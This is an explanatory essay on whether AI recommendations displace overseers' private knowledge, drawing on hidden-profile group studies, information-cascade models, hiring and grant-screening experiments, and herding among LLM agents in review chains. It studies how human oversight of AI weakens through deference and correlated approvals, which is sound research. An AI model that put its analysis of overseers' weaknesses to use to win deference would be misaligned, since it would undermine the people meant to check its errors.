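# Does AI advice crowd out the independent human knowledge that oversight depends on?

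## What an overseer knows that the AI does not, and how groups lose such knowledge

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person called the overseer reviews what an AI system produces and can overturn it. The overseer may be a doctor reading a scan that software has already graded, or an engineer who must approve code that an AI agent wrote. Overseers often work in an arrangement called AI-as-advisor, in which the AI makes a recommendation and the overseer decides after seeing it.

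An overseer who repeats the AI's reasoning on the same evidence delays the decision without improving it. To improve it, she needs something the AI lacks. This could be private information, meaning evidence that only she has, such as a remark a patient made while leaving the room, or it could be a different interpretation of evidence she shares with the AI. An independent judgment is one she forms without seeing the AI's answer or anyone else's, so that she doesn't copy their mistakes. Crowding out occurs when AI advice causes people to use, share or gather less private information.

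In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 80% and a person working alone is right in 70%. Their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Person alone right | Person alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| AI wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The AI errs in 200 cases, and the person alone would be right in 140 of them. As an overseer, she can therefore correct at most 140 errors. If she defers to the AI in half of those cases, she corrects 70. That leaves 130 errors, including 70 she would have avoided on her own and 60 in cases she would have got wrong anyway.

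However, she cannot simply insist on her own view, because the AI is right in 240 of the 380 cases where they disagree, and she is right in the other 140. She would get 700 answers right by always following her own judgment, 800 by always deferring to the AI, and 940 if she knew each time whom to believe. Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. She can't easily avoid both, because while she is deciding, the 140 cases look much like the 240. In each, the AI's answer differs from hers.

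Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a person who learned her trade from the same records as the AI will tend to miss the same cases, which would reduce the 140. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, a study of groups of AI agents, Han (2026) makes the general point that repeating a claim can increase consensus without adding independent evidence.

So an overseer's value lies in what she knows that the AI does not. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied what people do with facts that their colleagues don't know. The classic experiments did not involve AI, and their results are discouraging.

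### The hidden profile

A hidden profile is a group task in which each member's facts favour a worse option and only the pooled facts show which option is best. Suppose three people must choose between X and Y, and all strengths count equally. Everyone knows four strengths of X and two of Y, and each person also knows one strength of Y that the others don't. Each person therefore knows four strengths of X and three of Y, and prefers X. Together they know four strengths of X and five of Y, so the group should choose Y.

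All three would vote for X, so a vote will not find Y, even if the votes are weighted by confidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a courtroom version of this problem, in which three people all know the same two incriminating facts and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each person leans towards guilty, so any weighted sum of their verdicts does too, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

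Discussion can lead everyone to the right answer, but only if all three members share their extra facts about Y. If one member shares hers, the other two see X and Y tied at four facts each, but she has learned nothing new and still sees X ahead. If two members share theirs, both of them see a tie, and only the third member sees Y ahead.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the experiment that founded this line of research. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president, each described by sixteen facts. Candidate A had eight favourable facts and four unfavourable ones, while B and C each had four of both. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four unfavourable facts about A but only two of the eight favourable ones. Each member received a different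 two, so the group as a whole still had all the facts. The experimenters warned everybody that the descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might know more.

Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split facts. Discussion made things slightly worse. In the version that steered all members towards B, 61% preferred B before they talked and 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so in another version they divided first preferences between B and C, but A fared no better there. The seven groups with split facts that did choose A each had at least two members who had favoured it from the start, so there is little sign that discussion led any group to the answer.

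Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, attached explicit ratings to the candidates' characteristics and paid people for choosing the right candidate. This addressed two possible objections to the earlier finding, that "best" meant only having more of the attributes a separate sample of students had rated as desirable, and that participants had little reason to care. The groups still did worse than guessing would have done. Lightle and colleagues point to memory as a further cause, since people can share only what they remember.

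The result held up in a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports that the meta-analysis found groups whose information was split among members to be eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same meta-analysis. The amount of unique information a group pooled correlated with the quality of its decision at r = .56, which is large by the standards of the field. The correlation was weaker for how much the group focused its discussion on unique information (r = .25).

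These are correlations, and more capable groups may both share more and decide better. But *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), a separate meta-analysis of 72 studies and nearly 4,800 groups, also found that groups that shared more information performed better. It included tasks without a hidden profile.

In the experiment that Sharika and colleagues ran themselves, 23 of 44 groups found the right candidate, so groups do not always fail. But the participants could take notes, and they knew that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, which real committees are seldom told.

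### Why the facts stay hidden

The standard explanation is a model that Brodbeck and colleagues published in 2007. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its three parts. Groups bargain over the preferences members arrive with, they keep returning to facts everyone already knows, and their members put more trust in facts that someone else can confirm.

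The bargaining is easy to see in the 1985 data. Where three or all four members agreed before the discussion, their candidate won in 30 of 31 groups. An experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), described by Nicholson and colleagues, comes closer to showing cause. People solved the hidden profile 61% of the time when they read nothing about their supposed colleagues' preferences, but 28% of the time when they learned those preferences, even if one colleague favoured the right option. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. Learning others' preferences seems to do harm even before anyone argues for them. This is directly relevant to AI-as-advisor, where the recommendation comes before the person has said what she knows.

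Group members can repeat facts they all know without any bad motive. If each of three members has an even chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. A fact known to only one member comes up half the time, so the chance that all three of the extra facts about Y come up is 0.5³, or about 12%. Experts do this too. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians discussing two hypothetical cases were more likely to mention the facts that all three had, and mentioned them earlier.

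Repeating what everyone already knows may harm a group's decision mainly by using up time in which somebody could have said something new. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

Distrust of unconfirmed facts is the most troubling of these for an overseer. A fact seems more accurate and relevant when other group members say they have it too, an effect psychologists call social validation. Private information normally rests on one person's word. It is even harder to trust when the AI gives a neat list of documented reasons and the overseer has only something she noticed in a corridor.

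### When every fact is on the table

People can miss the best choice even when every relevant fact has been shared and they are deciding alone. *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) tested this by giving each participant partial information about job candidates, then having them read, alone, the record of a discussion in which the speakers exchanged every relevant fact. Nobody could withhold facts or press for an early agreement. Most people whose first information had been misleading still missed the best candidate. They rated facts that fitted their first preference as better information than facts that went against it, and this difference in rating accounted for their tendency to keep that preference.

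Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that people inspect a fact more closely when it contradicts what they believe, and so find more flaws in it. People could therefore stick to a wrong first preference without being stubborn. In a cleaner version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the discussion record with plain lists of facts. Of the people who read one list, stated a preference and then received the other two lists, 25% chose correctly. Of those who received the same three lists at once, without first stating a preference, 78% did. With a single list that removed the repetitions, the figure was 87%, but the difference from 78% could easily be chance. Among real three-person groups, one in 15 succeeded when the facts were split between members, while all five groups with full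 information succeeded.

The samples are small, with 15 to 18 people in each individual condition. The labelling also differed. The first list was labelled "your information" for people who stated a preference and a colleague's information for those who did not, so some of the gap may come from people overrating information labelled as their own. But the gap is very wide. Faulmüller and colleagues also calculated what it would mean for groups. Suppose all three members of a group learn every fact, each then has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer, and one member who sees it always convinces the rest. The group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If the majority decides instead, the probability is 16%.

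This complicates the idea of protecting oversight by having people make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. Their judgments are then independent, but they interpret new facts in light of those judgments, including any good reasons the AI gives. An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may instead adopt it as her starting preference and then give less weight to her own contrary evidence. Testing whether this happens requires experiments that include an AI.

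### Three ways to lose what someone knows

Private information can go unused, unspoken or ungathered. For example, a nurse may review an AI's ranking of patients by urgency. If she has noticed that one patient is confused, which the record does not show, but approves the low ranking anyway, her knowledge goes unused. If a doctor makes the final decision and she does not tell the doctor about the confusion, her knowledge goes unspoken. If the ranking is already on the screen when she starts her shift and she never checks on the patient, the knowledge goes ungathered.

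The distinction matters because the remedies differ and the evidence is uneven. The experiments in which people read a complete exchange of facts isolate unused knowledge, and the physicians' discussions show knowledge going unspoken. Ungathered knowledge hardly appears in this literature, because the experimenter hands out the facts. *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2003), a German study of how people rate information, offers one hint. Its participants preferred both to discuss and to request facts that fitted their existing preference. Ungathered knowledge is probably also the hardest of the three to detect outside the laboratory, because it leaves no trace and even the nurse who never went to the bedside does not know what she missed.

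Groups lost private information in all these ways before any AI joined them, so an overseer's silence beside an AI does not by itself show crowding out. To show that, a study has to compare what people use, say or look for when they have the advice and when they do not.

Four views compete over what that comparison will show and what to do about it. The first is that advice displaces human knowledge, because a person who sees an answer that is usually right has good reason to follow it and ignore her own evidence. When many people do so in turn, the result is an information cascade. The second is that people give AI too little weight, so their interventions introduce more errors than they correct. The third, more hopeful view, which Zercher and colleagues raise for teams whose knowledge is scattered among members, is that an AI can draw out and organise what people would otherwise keep to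 themselves. The fourth is that the overseer should not weigh the AI's answer at all. Instead, the human and the AI should judge separately, and their answers should be combined by a fixed rule.

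## Why following the AI can be sensible for each person and costly for the group

AI advice could displace human knowledge even if nobody is lazy or in awe of machines. Two economics papers from 1992 showed that people who reason well can end up ignoring what they know, because each learns from the choices of those who went before. Neither paper was about AI, but their reasoning applies, with little change, to people who oversee it.

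### How much an answer weighs

The reasoning is easiest to follow in log-odds. If the probability of "yes" is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are zero when yes and no are equally likely and positive when yes is more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the probability of the new evidence if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up. A source that is right with probability q adds ln(q/(1 − q)) when it points to yes and subtracts the same amount when it points to no.

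In the running example, where the AI is right in 80% of cases and a person alone in 70%, the AI's advice weighs ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the person's own evidence weighs ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Suppose that yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the AI answers yes, and her evidence points to no. The total is 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 in favour of yes, which is a probability of 63%. She should follow the AI. (The earlier count, 240 cases in 380, gives the same figure.)

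### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. People arrive one at a time and see where the earlier arrivals went. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A.

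The second person can work out what the first person's tip was. It cancels her own, so only the starting log odds are left, ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 in favour of A, and she goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is then in the same position and does the same, as does everyone after. All hundred eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

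If the second person had followed her own tip, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B. Her choice was sensible for her, but it harmed people further back in the queue, and none of that harm fell on her. Banerjee calls this the herd externality.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how quickly this happens and how often the herd is wrong in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

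If each person's signal is right with probability p = 0.7 and the odds start even, the first person's adoption adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the log-odds that the thing is good, because she follows her signal. If the second person also adopts, her choice is weaker evidence, because she may have had a good signal or may have had a bad one and tossed a coin. She had a 0.85 probability of adopting if the thing is good and 0.65 if it is bad, so her adoption adds ln(0.85/0.65) = 0.27. The total is now 1.12, and a bad signal would subtract only 0.85, so the third person adopts whatever her signal is. This starts an information cascade. Nobody's choice after that depends on her own evidence, so a thousand further adoptions leave the total at 1.12, a probability of about 75%.

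With these figures, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 0.04%. A cascade is correct with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is again 75%. One queue in four therefore settles on the wrong answer and stays there, however long it grows. If people could see each other's signals, the chance of a wrong answer would shrink towards zero as the queue grew.

### When the AI answers first

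Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that when people differ in accuracy and the most accurate person decides first, everyone else follows. They had in mind a veteran working among novices. An AI is in the same position if it is more accurate than any of its overseers and its answer is already on the screen when they start.

With the running figures, the cascade starts at the first overseer. She weighs 1.39 against 0.85 and approves the AI's recommendation, and so does every overseer after her. Accuracy stays at 80% whether there are five overseers or fifty, and whether or not they can see one another's decisions.

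Now suppose that the overseers write down their judgments before seeing the AI's answer or each other's, and somebody adds up the log-odds. Their errors are independent, as before. In 1,000 cases the result is:

| Independent overseers | The sum overturns the AI when | AI errors corrected | New errors | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | both disagree with it | 98 | 72 | 82.6% |
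| 3 | all three disagree with it | 69 | 22 | 84.7% |
| 5 | at least four disagree with it | 106 | 25 | 88.1% |

A lone overseer loses no accuracy by deferring to the AI, because her judgment, with a weight of 0.85, can never outweigh the AI's, at 1.39. Deferring starts to reduce accuracy when there is a second overseer. This is one reason why the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure for combining separate judgments, calls in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI. Five overseers who defer get 81 fewer right answers per thousand than if they had judged independently, even though each reasoned correctly from the information she had.

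Approvals from overseers who all saw the same advice are therefore not separate confirmations. In this example, they would all have signed whether the AI was right or wrong, so their signatures have a weight of ln(1/1), which is zero. A manager who took five of them for independent judgments would add 5 × 0.85 to the AI's 1.39 and conclude that the answer was 99.6% certain, when it is still 80% certain. A form with five signature boxes encourages this mistake, which is called correlation neglect and consists of treating sources as independent when they rest on some of the same evidence.

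Sharing one AI also makes people more likely to be wrong at the same time. Five people judging alone would all be wrong in about one case in 400, but if they follow the same AI, they are all wrong in one case in five, and none of them is then in a position to object. Banerjee makes the same point about herds. When people choose without seeing each other's choices, someone in a large enough population will always find the right option, whereas in a herd there may be nobody who does.

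A more accurate AI can even make things worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that later people are better off if the first decider is slightly less accurate than they are rather than slightly more accurate. Suppose the overseers in the running example decide in turn and see each other's decisions. If the AI is right 71% of the time, it just outweighs each overseer's evidence, so everybody follows it and accuracy is 71%. If it is right only 69% of the time, the first overseer trusts her own evidence, the next one learns something from her decision, and the group eventually settles on the right answer in 80% of cases.

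An AI can also help the group. Overseers who decide in turn without an AI also form cascades, and with these figures they end up right in 75% of cases. An AI that is 80% accurate improves on that, but one that is between 70% and 75% accurate leaves the later overseers worse off than they would be without it, although the first overseer still gains a little by following it.

Bikhchandani and colleagues remark that society might be better off if the most accurate people decided last, but that it is hard to see how such an order would arise by itself. Banerjee similarly suggests preventing the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice. People who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to this, because the few who choose first without guidance leave better evidence for the many who follow. An organisation that deploys an AI is better placed to arrange this than a crowd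 outside a restaurant, because it decides who sees what, and when.

### What the models leave out

These results depend on choices being all-or-nothing. An approval hides the overseer's own evidence, but a probability lets others recover it. Suppose an overseer reports a 63% chance that the AI's yes is right. Anyone who knows how accurate the AI is can subtract its log-odds of 1.39 from her 0.54 to get −0.85, which shows that her own evidence pointed to no. Had it pointed to yes, she would have reported 90%. Three such reports contain everything needed to reach 84.7% accuracy, even though all three overseers saw the advice first. Banerjee found no herding in a variant where people can choose any point on a scale and do better the closer they come to the truth. In practice, the subtraction works only if people's stated probabilities are accurate, and the information is lost if an overseer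 rounds her 63% up to "fairly confident, approve".

In the models, people also see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if earlier signals are visible too, a person who follows the crowd still adds her evidence to the common pool, and enough contrary evidence will eventually reverse the crowd's choice. Very little may be enough, because a cascade rests on little evidence. If the first overseer approves the AI's answer but notes that her own evidence pointed the other way, the public total falls from 1.39 to 0.54. The next overseer's own evidence, at 0.85, now outweighs that total, so her judgment can affect her choice again. In a simulation with p = 0.75, making public an average of ten signals per thousand people raised the share of queues that were in the right cascade by the thousandth person from 81% to 98%. The hidden-profile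 experiments are a reason for caution, because people in them were free to speak but mostly repeated what everyone already knew. However, a written note of what each overseer saw does not depend on how a conversation goes.

For oversight, the most important assumption is a limit on how strong one person's private evidence can be. Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that wrong herds can arise only if this limit exists. Without it, someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to go against the crowd, and everyone who chooses later will learn from her choice.

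An overseer's evidence is usually stronger in some cases than in others. A nurse usually knows little about a patient that isn't in the record, but occasionally she has seen something decisive. Suppose her evidence is 95% reliable in a quarter of cases and about 62% reliable in the rest, which still averages 70%, and the AI is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case. In the strong cases her evidence has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, more than twice that of the AI's advice, so she should keep to her own view. If she does so and defers to the AI in the rest, she is right in 84% of cases. One overseer who knows when she has something to add therefore improves accuracy more than two whose evidence is always 70% reliable. The result that accuracy stays at 80% applies to overseers whose evidence never outweighs the AI's, and the argument for displacement weakens to the extent that real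 overseers are like the nurse and can tell the two kinds of case apart.

Relaxing two other assumptions of the model makes the problem worse. The first is that everyone wants the same thing. In the published version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen (2000) let preferences differ and found that learning can stall in a new way: people keep making different choices forever, and no one can draw a clear lesson from the record of past choices. Something similar could happen if some reviewers approve whatever is probably right, others reject whatever might be dangerous, and the file records only their decisions. The second assumption is that everyone receives evidence without effort. An overseer who expects to follow the AI whatever she finds has little reason to look for evidence herself.

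### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in 1997. Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using and earned money if they were right. Each saw one private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. When the first guesses leaned one way strongly enough to justify ignoring a private draw, cascades usually formed, as the theory predicts.

Other researchers doubted that people were following the theory's reasoning. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reported an experiment in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than Bayes' rule did. Weizsäcker (2010) posed the largest challenge in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, which pooled 13 experiments. A player who wants to be right should abandon her own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right,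 but the average player did so only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most decisions were wrong.

If people treat AI advice this way, the displacement argument has a serious problem. In the running example, when the AI and the player disagree, the odds favour the AI by only about 1.7 to 1, so the average player would stick to her own view and be right 70% of the time instead of 80%.

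Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, replied that part of this stubbornness was a statistical artefact. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the private signals from the draws that happened to occur, although the experimenters had fixed the true reliability and told the players what it was. Using the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues confirmed that people follow others too little, but by less than Weizsäcker had found. The average player switched once the chance that her signal was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's estimate. When she should have followed others, she did so 60% of the time, compared with his 44%, and she still collected 87% of the money she could have earned. The correction is persuasive, since players who know the true reliability should act on it, whatever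 signals happen to be drawn. In the running example, the chance that her signal is wrong is 63%, so the average player would follow the AI on the newer estimate but keep her own judgment on Weizsäcker's.

Overseers who stubbornly stick to their own evidence are each less accurate than the AI, but they help the group because their recorded decisions are the independent judgments that the pooled total depends on. If this were the only effect, people's tendency to trust themselves too much would partly protect oversight from cascades.

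Later experiments are less reassuring. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave participants private signals that they knew to be right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. Participants then saw a series of guesses by other people, who all had 67% signals. Because those people were partly copying each other, even a long run of identical guesses contained no more information than two of their signals, which together give odds of 4 to 1, the same as advice from an AI with 80% accuracy. The strongest private signal gives odds of 6 to 1, so anyone who had one should always have followed it. But when the guesses that contradicted this signal outnumbered those that agreed with it by at least four, the average participant followed the majority. Participants with the strongest signals lost so much by doing this that they would have done better without seeing the others'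 guesses. Those with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake and went against the majority too often.

An overseer who behaved this way would resist the AI when she had little to add and defer when she held the evidence that could correct it, so the gain in the nurse example would largely disappear. However, a run of four or more identical guesses differs from one AI recommendation, and some of the effect probably comes from the number of people disagreeing with the participant. The experiment more closely resembles a case where an overseer sees the AI's answer with several colleagues' approvals beneath it.

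In one variation, March and Ziegelmeyer replaced the human guessers with a computer that participants knew to be using the available information correctly. People with strong signals then gave in even more readily. The share of participants the researchers classed as conformists rose from 34% with human guessers to 44% with the computer, while the share who leaned too heavily on their own signals fell from 49% to 16%. The participants seem to have discounted other people's guesses because those people might have been careless, and they had no such reason to discount the computer. If the same holds outside the laboratory, people would dissent less from an AI with a reputation for reasoning well than from a committee, even when their dissent would be justified.

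### When the later reviewers are also AIs

In some review chains, AI agents check one another's work and few or no people take part. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves that such a chain forms a cascade if each agent uses a language model to read its own text, then applies Bayes' rule to that reading and to earlier agents' decisions. This holds even if the agents share a limited number of their private observations. But these agents are built to reason as the 1992 models assume, so the theorem does not establish how ordinary language models behave when they see one another's answers.

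*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on 13 language models chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. With every model, showing the counts shifted recommendations away from those that agents made without them. The average effect was about nine times as strong as in a well-known human experiment of similar design when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as strong when the most recommended songs came first. In 15 of the 16 human runs, later choices moved back towards the songs that people preferred when they chose independently. The AI runs showed no such consistent recovery. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5,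 since overtaken by newer models, came close to the human level when the songs were listed by popularity. The human comparison is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. Songs also have no right answer, whereas a reviewer of code can run it. Every agent in a run was a copy of the same model, so even agents that saw no counts would tend to share the same blind spots, as would a chain of reviewers built on one model.

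## Experiments in which people knew something the AI did not

The laboratory experiments on herding asked people to guess about urns and coloured balls. In a closer test of oversight, researchers give people a relevant fact, withhold it from an AI, and see what people do when the AI's advice conflicts with what the fact suggests. Several teams have run experiments of this kind or similar ones, and their main results seem to disagree.

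### A score the AI could not see

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for displacement. The researchers recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and "personality fit", and the researchers chose a formula that determined who should be hired. Fit mattered most, with each extra point adding 1.5 to the log-odds of hiring, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1.0 for education. By comparison, the AI's advice in the running example shifts the log-odds by 1.39.

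Participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned the task from ten past hiring decisions. In the first twenty rounds, everyone saw only education and experience. In the next twenty, participants also saw the fit score. The researchers told them that the AI did not have it and showed them the same ten past decisions again with the fit scores filled in. The researchers had set the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit score but less accurate than people with it.

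In each round, participants made a decision alone, then decided again after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback between rounds. Of three randomly assigned groups, one read a single line of the AI's reasoning, another read three lines, and the third saw only an animation with the words "AI is thinking".

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, without fit score | Agreement with the AI, with fit score | Accuracy gained from first phase to second |
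|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants disagreed with the AI more often once they had the fit score, as they should have. But those who read the AI's reasoning disagreed less than those who didn't read it, and their accuracy improved less. This shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance for long reasoning (p = 0.002), but the evidence is weaker for brief reasoning (p = 0.042). Participants agreed with the AI almost equally often whether its reasoning was long or brief.

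Participants knew which fact the AI lacked, had already committed to their own answer, and earned money for being right, so ignorance is a poor explanation for this.

One of the arguments they might have read suggests a better explanation. The AI rejected a candidate with an education score of 1 and an experience score of 3 because the company had once turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. But the company had also hired someone with the same education as the person it turned down and less experience. Personality fit or chance must have made the difference, and the AI could see neither. An argument based on only two of the three scores can still seem complete and not remind the reader of the third.

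### How much knowledge was lost

People still used most of the information in the fit score, although the paper's title refers to crowding out. Even the group with long reasoning gained 15.0 points, 82% of the gain in the group without reasoning.

The real loss may be even smaller, because each gain is the difference in accuracy between two phases. Displayed reasoning can shrink that difference by lowering accuracy in the second phase, which would be crowding out, or by raising it in the first, which would be a benefit. For example, if one group improves from 60% to 78.2% and another from 62% to 78.2%, the second gains two points less, but both end up equally accurate and nobody has lost any knowledge. Chen and colleagues do report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when the AI was the better judge and people were right to rely on it.

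Second-phase accuracy is the measure that matters for oversight. The paper plots it but reports its significance tests on the gains. The agreement rates allow a rough estimate of the effect on second-phase accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, a person who switches to the AI's answer either corrects a mistake or makes one. Long reasoning raised first-phase agreement by 2.0 points, so if it only moved people towards the AI, it raised first-phase accuracy by at most 2.0 points. The shortfall in the gain was 3.2 points, so at least 1.2 points must come from worse decisions in the second phase. For brief reasoning, the same calculation attributes at least 0.7 points of the 2.0-point shortfall to worse second-phase decisions.

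By this estimate, long reasoning caused 12 to 32 additional errors per thousand decisions once participants had the fit score, or 7% to 18% of the benefit they got from the score. It also caused 44 more agreements with the AI per thousand, of which 28 to 38 would have been mistakes. These are point estimates, and sampling error could move them either way, but they suggest a real loss that is much smaller than "crowd out" implies.

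Three features of the design affect how far the result generalizes. The first is that the phases always came in the same order. The order alone cannot explain a difference between the groups, because all of them followed it. But people in the reasoning groups had read twenty plausible arguments, and agreed with nine in ten of them, before they received the fact that should have made them more sceptical, so a different order might have produced a smaller effect. However, an overseer who has worked with a reliable AI for months is in a similar position when something unusual comes up.

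The researchers also had a model condense the raw reasoning into three reasons that supported the decision, and for the short version they excluded any conclusion that sounded hard to reach. Raw reasoning often contains doubts and changes of mind, which might have made participants more cautious. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a neat, one-sided summary, which is close to what commercial chatbots show their users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of raw reasoning.

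The participants were also not expert recruiters, though 58% to 66% of each group reported some hiring experience. Chen and colleagues point out that experts may have more confidence in what they know, but may also find it harder to resist an argument that uses the jargon of their own field.

The experiment is also limited in what it can show about AI advisors in general, because it compares advice with reasons to advice without them. The 18.2 points are therefore a baseline for advice with reasons and provide little evidence of how much a bare recommendation worsens decisions. Measuring that would require comparing participants' decisions before and after they saw the advice, but the paper's main analysis concerns the decisions they made afterward.

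A separate experiment supports the finding about trust. In *Explaining Too Much?*, 559 people worked through ten problems modelled on the American law-school admission test, with help from a language model. Showing a summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer made people trust the model more, but they solved no more problems than people who saw only the answer. The participants had no private information that they could have neglected by trusting the model.

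### Written reasons in a real selection process

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises, during the first round of its 2024 competition for ideas to make health care fairer. In the experiment, 228 screeners decided which of 48 real proposals met the minimum standard. The researchers classed the 72 screeners who had ties to the platform, such as staff, sponsors and reviewers, as experts. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written justification.

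Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failure on an objective criterion, such as whether the application was complete or met a stated requirement, adding a written justification made no difference. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts and non-experts behaved alike, which suggests that knowing the field may not protect people from a well-written argument.

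The difference between the criteria fits what happened in the hiring task. A screener can check an objective claim against the application, so the AI's prose adds little. A claim that a proposal lacks originality is much harder to check, and screeners seem to rely on the prose instead of evidence. Screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail an application on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with reasons. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to find support for their doubts.

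Following the AI more often is harmless if the AI is right, but versions of the study differ slightly on whether recommendations with written reasons improved decisions. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reported that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and that adding reasons made no difference to that improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who read the reasons were less likely to overturn the AI when it was wrong, and they rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have kept.

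This is weaker evidence of crowding out than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the screeners judged the same applications as GPT-4 and had no fact that the researchers had withheld from it, so they could lose only their own reading of the proposal or the habit of checking. Second, a "wrong" decision here means one that differs from the panel's, and panels can be mistaken about early-stage ideas, particularly on the subjective criteria where the written reasons had an effect.

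### Better individuals and worse groups

Measuring each person's accuracy can miss some of the loss. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) combined a mathematical model, experiments and simulations to study how AI advice affects "unique human knowledge", its term for what people know and an AI doesn't. Advised people became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and their unique knowledge shrank. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of advised people did far worse than groups of people who had worked without AI.

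The running example shows how both can be true. Suppose each person takes the AI's answer half the time, at random, and otherwise uses her own judgment. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but she is right 85% of the time when the AI is right and only 35% of the time when it is wrong. So when the AI is wrong, a majority vote of such people will usually be wrong too, however many of them vote.

| People voting | Majority right, no advice | Majority right, with advice |
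|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 25 | 98% | 81% |

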